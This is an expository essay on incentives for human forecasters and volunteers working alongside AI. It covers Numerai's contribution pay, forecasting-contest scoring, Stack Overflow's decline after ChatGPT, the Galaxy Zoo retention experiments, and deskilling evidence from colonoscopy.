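People who can change a shared forecast more than once also have to decide when to reveal what they know. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that this depends on whether their information and other people's are substitutes or complements. Substitutes are each worth less to someone who already has the other. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are probably substitutes for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Complements are each worth more to someone who already has the other. The temperature or the dew point alone is little help in predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

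Suppose Alice can report both before and after Bob, who reports only once. If she reveals her information immediately, she earns what it is worth alone. If she waits, Bob earns what his information is worth alone, and she earns what hers adds to it. Say each piece is worth 0.10 points alone and the two are worth 0.15 together. Alice earns 0.10 by going first and 0.05 by waiting. If each piece is worth 0.02 alone but the two are still worth 0.15 together, she earns 0.02 by going first and 0.13 by waiting.

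Chen and Waggoner prove a general version of this for any number of traders. With strong enough substitutes, everyone hurries to reveal what they know in every equilibrium. With strong enough complements, everyone delays as long as possible, and the forecast stays poor until near the end. The definitions have to be strong because Alice could reveal only part of her information.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) shows that, under the logarithmic score, pieces of information are substitutes if they are independent once the outcome is known. Two clinicians whose mistakes on a set of X-rays are unrelated would therefore want to report early. But an engineer who knows that a part is late and a manager who knows that the project has no spare time would each prefer to wait for the other.

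Changing the scoring rule won't always solve this, since Chen and Waggoner find that some information isn't substitutable under any rule. The organisation can instead assign each person a time to make their one report, so that nobody gains by waiting. It can also put people with complementary knowledge in a team and pay them jointly. Choosing the order at random helps too when people's information is substitutable, because otherwise the fastest person collects most of the reward, and others may report after only an hour's work to avoid losing it to someone else. Each person's average pay over random orders is their Shapley value, with the machine's forecast as the starting point.

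### How Numerai pays for contribution

Numerai, a hedge fund, is the longest-running large example of contribution pay. Outside data scientists submit their models' predictions about stocks, and Numerai combines them into its Meta Model and trades on the result. According to Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* (2026), thousands of models take part, and the combination outperforms any single model the firm has built. Numerai (2026) reports paying $254,137 for December 2025.

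Participants can stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, on their models. They earn more NMR if a model scores well, and Numerai destroys part of the stake if it scores badly. According to Numerai's *Staking*, this is meant to separate serious predictions from noise, since even a random submission will sometimes score well. Models without a stake still get scores but have no weight in the Meta Model, so stakes determine how much influence people have as well as what they earn.

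The main measure of contribution is Meta Model Contribution, or MMC. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the steps. Numerai ranks a model's predictions and rescales them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and does the same to the Meta Model's. It then subtracts the part of the model's predictions that the Meta Model's can explain, and measures how well the remainder moves with the target, a measure of how the stocks later performed. If c is the covariance of a model's rescaled predictions with the target, C is the Meta Model's and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, this works out as

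MMC = c − ρC

Suppose C is 0.03. A model that is as good as the Meta Model and has a 0.95 correlation with it has an MMC of 0.0015. A weaker model with a covariance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.3 has an MMC of 0.011, more than seven times as much. An exact copy of the Meta Model has an MMC of zero.

Numerai has also tried to measure contribution to its profits directly. Before trading, it passes the Meta Model's predictions through an optimiser, a program that chooses the portfolio and limits certain risks. A model could therefore have a good score without affecting what the fund bought. In 2022, Numerai introduced True Contribution to estimate how much each model changed the portfolio's returns.

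Numerai first measured contribution by leaving each participant out in turn. Under this method, identical predictions got different scores if their stakes differed, and anyone without a stake got zero. Numerai replaced it with a gradient, which measures how returns would change if a participant's stake grew very slightly. To make the result steadier, it set a random half of the stakes to zero, recalculated the gradient, and averaged over 100 such rounds.

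Numerai dropped this measure less than two years later. Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* calls it a black box that depended on the optimiser's settings, which differed between the firm's funds and changed over time. Participants can calculate MMC themselves from data Numerai publishes. Numerai also redesigned the target to include most of what the optimiser does, so that MMC would come closer to measuring a model's value to the fund.

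According to the announcement, when contribution pay was optional, many people with large stakes chose to be paid only for their correlation with the target, and earned money while making the portfolio worse. The average return on stakes was 30.65% in a year when the fund did badly. Numerai wrote that it hoped fewer people would stake after the change, because it could benefit from losing weak participants.

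Despite the announcement's title, Numerai kept some pay for accuracy. For rounds opening since 6 November 2026, the return on a stake in its main tournament is

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC

NCORR is the correlation of a model's predictions with the target after Numerai removes a standard set of factors, and NMMC is the corresponding measure of contribution to the Meta Model. A participant can gain at most 200% of the stake in a round and lose at most 100%. Suppose someone stakes 10 NMR and has an NCORR of 0.01 and an NMMC of 0.005. They gain 8% from NCORR and 16% from NMMC, for a total of 2.4 NMR. A model with the same NCORR that added nothing to the Meta Model would still gain 0.8 NMR, so participants can still earn money by imitating others, though less than they would for original work.

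These scores are for models, which can produce predictions for many stocks every day with almost no extra human effort. Numerai's experience is good evidence about how people respond to contribution pay, but much weaker evidence about whether such pay would motivate a clinician to study each film or a forecaster to spend a day on one question.

### What participants objected to

In the forum thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, a Numerai representative wrote that a model with good accuracy and no MMC only provides what the firm and others already know. One participant disagreed, pointing out that if the Meta Model predicted the target perfectly, every model would have an MMC of zero and nobody would be paid for contribution. Yet Numerai would still need people to submit those models every round.

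Both have a point, as the earlier example of twenty equally good forecasters with independent errors shows. Together they reduce the error variance from one person's 2.25 to 0.11, an improvement of 2.14. But removing any one of them makes little difference, so their leave-one-out contributions add up to only 0.12. An organisation that paid only for those contributions would pay for about 6% of the improvement, and the group may fall apart if nobody earns enough to stay. Paying partly for accuracy, as Numerai does, is one way to cover the difference.

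Participants also worried that paying only for MMC would lead everyone to chase whatever the Meta Model missed. If they all retrain their models to fill the same gap, the Meta Model may overcorrect and develop a new one. Numerai has since announced a penalty that should discourage this. For rounds opening from 14 November 2026, it reduces the gains of models with high churn, meaning their predictions change a lot between rounds. A model with an average churn of 0.1 keeps all its gains, one with 0.2 keeps 54%, and one with 0.3 keeps 24%.

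Another complaint was that influence depends on money as well as skill. In the discussion of the 2023 announcement, a participant calculated that the 50 largest stakes made up 63.3% of the Meta Model. The 33 that had done worse than average over the past year made up 48.7%. Gains and losses should eventually shift influence towards better models, but the participant thought this would take years.

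Many objected to the frequent changes themselves. Numerai used three different payout formulas in 2026 alone, and in January 2025 it drastically cut payouts in its cryptocurrency tournament, effective immediately (Numerai, 2025). Some changes fixed real faults, but people have less reason to spend months on a model if the measure of its value may change before they finish. One participant suggested testing new rules for several months in a separate competition without stakes.

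### Duplicate accounts, contrarian reports and unsteady pay

Someone who opens several accounts gains nothing under a market scoring rule, because the payments for several small moves add up to the payment for one large move. Numerai pays in proportion to the stake, so splitting a stake between ten identical models doesn't raise the total return either. Extra accounts can become profitable when an organisation pays something per account, such as a sign-up bonus or a prize for rank. Numerai paid a leaderboard bonus until 2020. Its *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* contrasts the risk that people would exploit that bonus with MMC, which the firm had designed to resist attack.

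Contribution pay can also tempt people to disagree for the sake of it. Random disagreement earns nothing on average under MMC, but limits on losses can make it profitable. Suppose a model with no skill is equally likely to gain or lose 150% before Numerai caps its losses at 100%. It would gain 150% half the time and lose 100% the other half, an average profit of 25%. Returns would have to be extremely volatile for this to matter, but an organisation that protects contributors from losses should check that it isn't paying them to gamble.

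A subtler problem arises when the organisation averages people's forecasts with the machine's and pays them for the improvement. Suppose the machine's forecast is 0.9 and a person believes 0.8. If they report 0.8, the average is 0.85. They can earn more by reporting 0.7, which brings the average to 0.8. This does no harm if only one person does it. But suppose two people both believe 0.8, and each expects the other to be honest. Both report 0.7, and the average of all three forecasts falls to 0.77, lower than either of them believes. The market scoring rule avoids this by letting each person set the new forecast directly.

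Unsteady pay is harder to fix. In the 2023 discussion, one participant warned that large stakes can ruin even people with good models. Suppose a stake is equally likely to grow by 60% or shrink by 50% in each round. The average return is 5% per round, but one good round and one bad round turn 100 into 80. Someone who keeps reinvesting everything will probably lose most of it. Numerai's current system reduces this risk by spreading stakes over 64 overlapping rounds and letting people choose a constant stake instead of reinvesting their gains. But it ties up the money in each round for about three months, in a currency whose value can change during that time.

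### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Many organisations avoid small, erratic payments by giving a prize to the forecaster with the best score. As the earlier example of two forecasters showed, a prize can make it worthwhile to report a more extreme probability than one believes. Witkowski and colleagues describe a real case from a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, run by the data science platform Kaggle. The winner modelled both who would win each game and what competitors were likely to submit, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

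Having many questions doesn't necessarily make people honest. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a forecaster who is far ahead may understate their confidence instead of exaggerating it. Suppose one person knows that the probability of each event is 0.9, while everyone else reports 0.5. With at least 32 events, the leader is more likely to win by reporting 0.7 than 0.9, because caution reduces the risk of losing the lead to bad luck. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and neither is sure what the other will report.

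Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest whose winner depends only on the forecasts and outcomes can always make honesty the single best choice. Their solution is to add a lottery. With n forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, each person wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

If the forecasters who believe 0.8 and 0.9 are scored by 1 minus the Brier score and both report honestly, the one at 0.8 wins 48.5% of the time when the event happens and 58.5% of the time when it doesn't. By her own beliefs, her overall chance of winning is 50.5%. Exaggerating to 0.95 would lower it to 49.4%, whereas in an ordinary contest it would raise her chance from 20% to 80%.

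The lottery rewards honesty but gives the best forecaster only a small advantage. With ten people, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 20%. Everyone also starts with a 1/n chance, so a second account nearly doubles a person's chance, and the organiser would have to check identities. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honesty is still the best strategy, provided that learning about one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast on another.

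Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, say they know of no meaningful competition that has used such a lottery, partly because organisers don't want to pick winners at random. They propose scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts instead of against the outcome. For each person and question, the method uses the outcomes of the other questions to learn which other forecasters to trust, combines their forecasts, and measures how far the person was from the combined forecast. Suppose someone forecasts 6% for an event with a true probability of 5%, and the event happens. Their Brier score is a very poor 0.88, but if the combined forecast was 4%, their error under WOMAC is only 0.0004.

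This removes much of the luck. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted people's performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did. WOMAC's effect on honesty is less certain. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium when an organiser scores people against the true probability, but they don't prove it for the combination WOMAC uses instead.

WOMAC is also a poor way to reward people for knowing something that others don't. Suppose everyone else copies a machine's forecast of 0.9, and one person has good reason to say 0.8. The combined forecast is 0.9, so the copiers get perfect scores and the person who could have improved the forecast comes last. An organisation could use WOMAC to find generally skilled forecasters, but shouldn't use it to pay for contributions to an aggregate.

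### Choosing between flat, accuracy and contribution pay

Flat pay is common even on platforms that use market scoring rules. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a forecasting project funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA that ran from 2011 to 2013. DAGGRE scored its users with a market scoring rule but did not tie their pay to performance. It had about 300 users a month and a budget of $3,000 a month to pay them. Its successor, SciCast, also used a market scoring rule, but planned for ten times as many users and no pay.

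| | Flat pay | Pay for accuracy | Pay for contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the machine | Earns full pay | Earns almost as much as careful work | Earns nothing |
| Doing more research | Earns nothing extra | Earns a little more as the machine improves only if rates rise | Has the same reward as under accuracy pay |
| Sharing what one knows | Costs nothing | Costs little, unless there is a prize for rank | Can give the reward to someone else |
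| Monthly income | Steady | Fairly steady | Depends heavily on luck |
| Main cost to the organisation | Work that people may not do | Answers the machine already had right | Measuring contributions and covering losses |

Flat pay suits work that the organisation can observe, such as attending a review or writing down reasons for a forecast. Accuracy pay works best when people can't see the machine's answer, because then they can't earn it by copying. Contribution pay is the only one of the three under which copying earns nothing, but it takes a lot of questions to measure a person's contribution reliably. In the example at the start of this section, someone who answers 50 questions a year has an expected gain slightly smaller than its standard error, so a year's bonus would reflect luck at least as much as insight.

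An organisation with so few questions could pay mostly a flat rate, plus a smaller bonus based on a team's contribution and split equally among its members. In a team of ten, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and members have a reason to share what they know. But each member receives only a tenth of the reward for their own extra work, so the bonus has to be ten times as large to give them the same incentive as an individual bonus.

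## Why contributors leave and what has kept them

Many contributors are volunteers who give their time because they enjoy the work, want recognition, or believe that someone needs their help. A machine that does the same work better can weaken all of these motives, and can also leave volunteers with too little to do. An organisation that is losing volunteers has to find out which of these is happening, because the remedies differ.

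Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, shows how hard it can be to tell why contributors leave. Its users answer one another's questions for free and earn reputation points for good answers. Other users vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could get an immediate answer without asking anyone.

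### How far Stack Overflow has declined

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the number of posts on Stack Overflow with the number on four similar sites. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The true effect was probably larger, since ChatGPT may have drawn some people away from the comparison sites too.

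Both experienced users and beginners posted less. Averaged over the six months, posts fell by about 22% among people with 1 to 10 earlier posts and among those with 11 to 100, by about 15% among people with more than 100, and by only 8% among people posting for the first time. But according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), Burtch and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, while more experienced contributors remained active. The two teams used different methods to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT.

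The decline has since become a near-total collapse. The table shows the number of new questions reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which took its figures from Stack Overflow's public query tool.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

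The site was already shrinking before ChatGPT. Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate, the site would have received about 817,000 questions in 2025, so the earlier trend could account for roughly two fifths of the fall between 2022 and 2025. AI is the obvious explanation for the rest.

Some people blame the site's moderators. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users ran into an obstacle such as closure, silence or an unexplained negative score. Strict moderation may explain why people left so readily once they had an alternative, but it can't explain why the decline suddenly sped up in late 2022, because it was years old by then. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) points out that ChatGPT, unlike the moderators, is polite and answers every question.

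After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month, according to a working paper by Sharma and Li described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders*. Sharma and Li called a question novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. After seven months, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total.

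The remaining questions are also harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used AI to sort 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from an earlier average of 33.5% to 6.7%, and the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

If the Python figures hold for the whole site, people have lost interesting work as well as drudgery. The number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. An expert visiting the site now would find far fewer questions worth answering, even though they make up a higher proportion of the total.

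### Fewer questions, or fewer people willing to answer

A site can lose activity because people stop asking questions or because they stop answering them. Sun (2026) separates the two in a model in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*. Suppose programmers post 100 questions a day, and 80 people are each willing to answer one. At most 80% of the questions can get an answer. If programmers take 40 of the questions to AI instead and all 80 people stay, the remaining 60 questions can all get answers. If half of the 80 people also leave, at most 40 of the 60 questions, or 67%, can get an answer.

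If a site gets fewer questions but the share that get answered holds steady or rises, this suggests that the site has mainly lost demand for answers. If that share falls too, people who used to answer are leaving. This test works only where answerers were already scarce, because a site with 200 people available to answer 100 questions could lose half of them and still answer every question.

In Sun's model, people can stop answering even if they care about the site as much as ever. AI makes them more productive in their own work, so they give up more of that work for each hour they spend helping strangers. The most able people leave first because they have the most to gain from working on their own projects.

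AI may also drive contributors away by making expertise less visible. The business researcher Kenny Ching tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that less established users tended to leave first, but that departures among high-reputation users sped up and gradually closed the gap. Ching argues that experts leave because a chatbot's answer looks much like theirs, so their effort no longer earns them recognition.

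The timing of departures can't show that this was the reason, and other evidence suggests it wasn't. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed people who had mostly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards they posted fewer answers, with an initial drop of about 0.22 per person per week from about 3.8, but the share of their answers that askers accepted rose by about 2.3 percentage points. People who had mostly asked questions began writing answers that looked more like ChatGPT's, and their acceptance rate fell by 2 percentage points. Askers could apparently still tell experts from people using a chatbot, at least in 2023, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now.

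Kim and colleagues also report that habitual askers gave more answers on average after ChatGPT's release, but that average covers only those who were still answering. The increase therefore may not mean that AI turned some askers into contributors. Among the habitual askers, 4,506 stopped answering, 2,802 continued, and only 611 started. Multiplying the size of each group by its average number of answers suggests that their total output fell by about 43%. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose people who had been unusually active the year before.

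Contributors can also lose motivation when fewer people ask questions. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that posts fell by 15% on average and questions by 10%, which implies that answers fell more than questions, though the estimate for questions is imprecise. Users with more than ten earlier posts cut their answers more than their questions. The researchers suggest that answering brought less recognition as the audience shrank. People who get less recognition may then answer less often, so questions take longer to be answered and others have another reason to ask a chatbot instead.

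A smaller site for programmers who use the Ethereum blockchain shows how hard Sun's test is to apply. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. The wait should have shortened if all the answerers had stayed, so many seem to have left. But the wait would also grow if the remaining questions were harder. The most experienced users' share of accepted answers had already dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, before AI assistants could have driven them away. A slump in cryptocurrency prices could also explain part of the fall in questions.

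Sun finds that encouraging people to publish solutions they reached with AI would make up for some of the lost questions, but wouldn't bring back the people who answer them. An organisation should therefore track waiting times and the share of questions answered, separately for easy and hard questions. A forecasting platform or a scientific project has an advantage over Stack Overflow because it chooses its own questions, so it can look for more work that needs people if it runs short.

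### Telling volunteers what the project needs them for

The best experiment on keeping volunteers working alongside an AI took place at Galaxy Zoo, where members of the public classify images of galaxies. Most volunteers make a few classifications and never return. *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science* (Gal, Segal and colleagues, 2022) studied 4,971 users between May and September 2019. New users could choose the old workflow, which showed them galaxies in sequence, or a new one in which an AI classified the galaxies first and prioritized those it was unsure about.

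The researchers randomly divided people who chose the new workflow into five groups. Four groups saw a short message at the start of each session, and the fifth saw none. The most successful message said that computer models were classifying the easy galaxies and added, "We need you to classify the hard ones!"

| Average per person | Old workflow | New workflow, no message | New workflow, "hard ones" message |
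|---|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 19.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 |
| Sessions | 1.47 | 3.08 | 4.12 |

The message raised the number of classifications by 29%. People came back more often but didn't do significantly more in each session. Their answers agreed with earlier volunteers' classifications about as well as the other groups' answers did, so the extra work doesn't seem to have been careless.

The difference between the old and new workflows is much weaker evidence, because people chose between them, and those who chose to work with an AI may have been keener from the start. When Gal and colleagues matched people who behaved similarly within a session, the new workflow with the "hard ones" message still led to significantly more sessions than the old one, but the new workflow without a message no longer did. Matching can't rule out other differences between the groups, such as age or interest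 in astronomy.

Even the comparison between randomly chosen groups has a flaw. The researchers removed 456 people who asked to stop receiving messages, and nobody in the group without messages could be removed for that reason. If these people were spread evenly over the four message groups, each group lost about one in eight of its members. If they had all classified nothing, putting them back would lower the average for the "hard ones" message to about 40, still above 36 but by a much smaller margin. If they were frequent visitors who had grown tired of the message, removing them made it look less effective than it was. The study also left out 84 extremely active users, so it doesn't show how to keep the people who do the most.

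The effect depended on the message's wording. A message explaining that a computer was learning from people's classifications also led them to do significantly more classifications than people who saw no message. Two other messages had no clear effect on the number of classifications. One described how people and computers were more efficient together. The other told people that a computer had already classified the galaxies but could be wrong, and asked them to help make the results more accurate. People who saw this last message did spend longer on each galaxy.

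This last message is closest to what organisations tell people who check an AI's output. The experiment suggests that it may encourage care without giving people much reason to return. An organisation could instead tell its checkers which cases the AI tends to get wrong and why a person might do better. For example, if a hospital's records show that its software often misses fractures in children's wrists, the hospital might explain this to its checkers.

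Such messages have to be true and stay true. Galaxy Zoo could honestly say it needed people for hard galaxies because its AI was sending them the ones it was uncertain about. If a forecasting platform says it needs people's judgment and then ignores their forecasts, contributors may find out and will have less reason to believe it next time. Whenever the platform adopts a better AI, it should check its claims against the held-out tests described earlier. If people no longer improve its forecasts on some subject, it should thank them and offer them a different subject.

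### Removing the easy cases

Letting AI decide the cases it is confident about saves people's time but also changes their work. *Citizen science frontiers* reports that in projects on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Galaxy Zoo, combining human and machine classifications gave better results than either alone, and assigning tasks cleverly saved further effort. But it warns that some design choices can put volunteers off and leave them fewer chances to discover something unexpected.

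A wildlife project might use software to remove photographs that are empty or easy. Suppose these make up half of its photographs, and a typical volunteer looks at 40 before stopping. Without the software, that volunteer deals with 20 hard ones. With it, all the photographs are hard, so the project gains as long as each volunteer still looks at more than 20. If the software can remove nine photographs in ten, the volunteer would have dealt with only four hard ones without it, so the project gains even if people now stop after five.

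This calculation nearly always makes removing easy cases seem worthwhile, but it counts only the current batch of photographs. Someone who gives up after five is less likely to take part in next year's survey. Easy cases can also be a rest between difficult ones, and an animal may be more exciting after a run of empty photographs. A project can test the effect of easy cases by giving random groups of volunteers different mixtures and counting how many people are still active months later. In the Galaxy Zoo experiment, a comparison of single sessions would have shown no benefit from the "hard ones" message.

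Newcomers have the most to lose when AI takes over the easy cases, because they learn on them. Gravity Spy, a Zooniverse project that sorts disturbances in the data from gravitational-wave detectors, uses AI to keep these cases available to newcomers. Gal and colleagues describe how the AI sends images to beginner, intermediate and advanced levels, and the project assigns volunteers to levels by their estimated expertise and reliability. Researchers who studied the project call this co-learning, because people learn from images the AI has sorted and the AI learns from people's answers.

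Progress through the levels gives volunteers a visible reward and prepares them for the cases where the project most needs help, but the evidence that it keeps them is weak. Gal and colleagues mention simulations in which ways of dividing work between people and machines raised productivity up to eightfold, but simulations of past classifications can't show whether volunteers would have stayed.

### What training stops people noticing

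Training can also take away one of the attractions of volunteering, the chance of finding something nobody expected. In 2007, a Dutch schoolteacher, Hanny van Arkel, noticed a smudge in a Galaxy Zoo image. It was a cloud of gas lit by a quasar (the extremely bright centre of a galaxy) that had since faded. In *The training–discovery paradox*, Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues (2026) examined 206 discoveries by volunteers to see whether training makes such finds less likely.

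| Training | Discoveries the project was looking for | Unexpected discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | 132 | 19 |
| Examples only | 9 | 1 |
| None | 20 | 25 |

Among people who had learned explicit rules, 87% of discoveries were of the kind the project wanted, compared with 44% among people with no training. But most of the training was on Zooniverse, while most of the untrained volunteers were on the nature-recording sites eBird and iNaturalist, where people choose what to look at. The table also doesn't show how many people received each kind of training, so we can't tell whether trained people make fewer unexpected discoveries or may only make more of the expected kind.

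Ogunseye and colleagues therefore ran an eye-tracking experiment in which people learned to identify a type of creature. Those who had learned explicit rules looked at features irrelevant to identification 34% less often than untrained people did. When they saw something unfamiliar, they tended to say which expected features it lacked instead of describing what was new about it. People who had learned from examples kept looking at a wider range of features. The experiment shows that learning explicit rules narrows attention, but overlooking irrelevant features in a test doesn't show that people would miss a discovery.

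A project that needs accurate answers has to train its volunteers, but it can teach with examples where possible and set aside some images for free exploration. It should also make odd findings easy to report and tell volunteers what came of their reports. Such reports may be especially useful alongside an AI. In another Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers looked through about 200,000 images that an AI had searched for anomalies, and they were better than the AI at rejecting uninteresting anomalies such as camera faults.

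The same applies to people who check an AI's output, as the earlier experiments with planted letters suggested. An organisation that scores checkers on a list of known errors should also reward them for reporting problems that aren't on the list.

### Why people still play chess and Go

People don't necessarily give something up when a machine gets better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people still play and watch chess. Many train with programs far stronger than Deep Blue. Some top players do get discouraged. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, giving the dominance of AI as a reason.

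People still play chess because they want to beat each other, and a program that could beat both players doesn't change who wins. But when people answer questions or label images, much of the satisfaction comes from producing something useful. If a machine produces it faster and better, that satisfaction may disappear, even if they enjoyed the work.

Forecasting combines both kinds of motive. Someone who forecasts for the competition may not mind that an AI is more accurate, as long as they can still compete with people. A platform could keep these forecasters by running a separate human ranking alongside the one that includes bots. That wouldn't help someone who forecasts to inform a decision, because they need to see that their forecasts changed it.

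A ranking of human forecasters keeps them participating, but if it rewards accuracy, they can still climb it by copying the AI. The analogy with chess is weaker here because secretly using a program is cheating in chess but may not break any rule in forecasting.

### Credit and feedback

Stack Overflow gives most of its credit for answers, which AI has made easy to produce. Kim and colleagues suggest that sites should credit people for contributions AI can't already provide, such as first-hand experience, corrections, counterexamples, tests of whether a solution works, and newly discovered problems. A programmer who found that a popular AI answer fails on the latest version of some software would then get more credit than one who posted ten plausible answers.

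According to Gal and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues found that people on Stack Overflow change their behaviour more as they get closer to earning a badge. A badge for 100 answers will therefore encourage people to post more answers, and the quickest way to do that now is to copy them from a chatbot. A badge for corrections that other users have confirmed is harder to earn without doing the work.

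Feedback can show contributors that they made a difference when a ranking can't. But over a few dozen questions, one person's leave-one-out score is mostly luck, and a score that switches between positive and negative from month to month would probably discourage people more than help them.

It may be better to tell people about particular cases. A labelling project could tell a volunteer that their objection led it to correct a label, and a forecasting platform could name the comment that made others change their minds. For overall results, the platform could report the whole group's contribution, which it can measure more reliably. It should report bad months as well as good ones, because praise given regardless of results soon becomes meaningless.

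Feedback has to come after people have given their answers, so that their judgments stay independent. On questions that take years to resolve, the platform can still quickly tell people whether anyone used their forecast or replied to their reasons.

### Pay that crowds out goodwill

Paying volunteers can make them less likely to stay. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that paying people for something they already enjoy can reduce their interest in doing it without pay, although the effect depends on the kind of reward and how people interpret it. Suppose a volunteer gets satisfaction worth $10 from an hour of classifying galaxies. If the project offers $2 an hour and the volunteer starts to see the work as a badly paid job, the total reward may fall from $10 to little more than $2.

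Small payments are therefore riskier than either no payment or a proper wage. They are also hard to withdraw, because people who have come to see the work as a job may not go back to doing it for nothing. Under contribution pay, someone who meant to help can even end the month owing money. A project could avoid these problems by covering volunteers' costs or giving them something useful in return, such as access to data or a named credit in a publication.

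Volunteers choose when to turn up and which tasks to do, so an organisation can't rely on them to check a thousand dull cases by Friday. If it needs that, it should hire people at a proper wage and keep the paid work separate from the volunteer work. It should also be open about who gets paid and why, because volunteers who learn that others earn money for the same task may feel exploited. A company that profits from volunteers' work has even more to explain, particularly if it uses their answers to train the AI that will replace them.

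## How quickly unaided skill declines

People who keep working beside a machine may still lose the ability to work without it, a problem known as deskilling. This worry is much older than modern AI. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service warned of "meteorological cancer", his term for forecasters starting to pass on the computer's predictions instead of analysing the weather themselves. Six years later, Bainbridge argued that industrial operators lose skills they don't use. An organisation needs to know how fast this happens to decide how often its people have to practise.

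### Telling lost skill from other problems

Suppose a hospital's clinicians read 88% of X-rays correctly before the hospital installed fracture-detection software. A year later, the software fails for a day and they read only 80% correctly. They may have lost some of their skill, or they may also have read the films less carefully because they were used to the software catching what they missed. Clinicians who joined after the software arrived may never have learned to read films as well as their older colleagues.

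The hospital can find out by retesting clinicians under better conditions, using new films of the same difficulty. It should give them enough time and a reward for accuracy, and make clear that nobody will check their answers.

| Problem | Unaided score before the software | Score on the day it failed | Score in the new test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attention | 88 | 80 | 88 | A reason to look carefully |
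| Lost skill | 88 | 80 | 80 | Practice |
| Skill never learned | None | 80 | 80 | Teaching |

The last two rows differ only in the earlier score, so the hospital has to test people before it introduces the software. It can compare newcomers' scores with those of people who reached the same stage of training without the software. If possible, it should also keep a few clinicians working without the software to check that nothing else has changed. A drop from 88 to 80 on two sets of 100 films could easily be bad luck for one clinician, but the same average drop among ten clinicians is almost certainly not due to luck.

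Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that an expert can also fail because they haven't been following the current situation. Even a skilled pilot who takes over from the autopilot mid-flight may do badly at first because they don't know where the aircraft is. A better display might fix that, but practice without the autopilot won't.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

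The most direct evidence of deskilling from AI comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The date determined whether it was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

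The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

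The main objection is that the patients may have been different. After Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues reply that, after they adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas than women, so detection should have risen.

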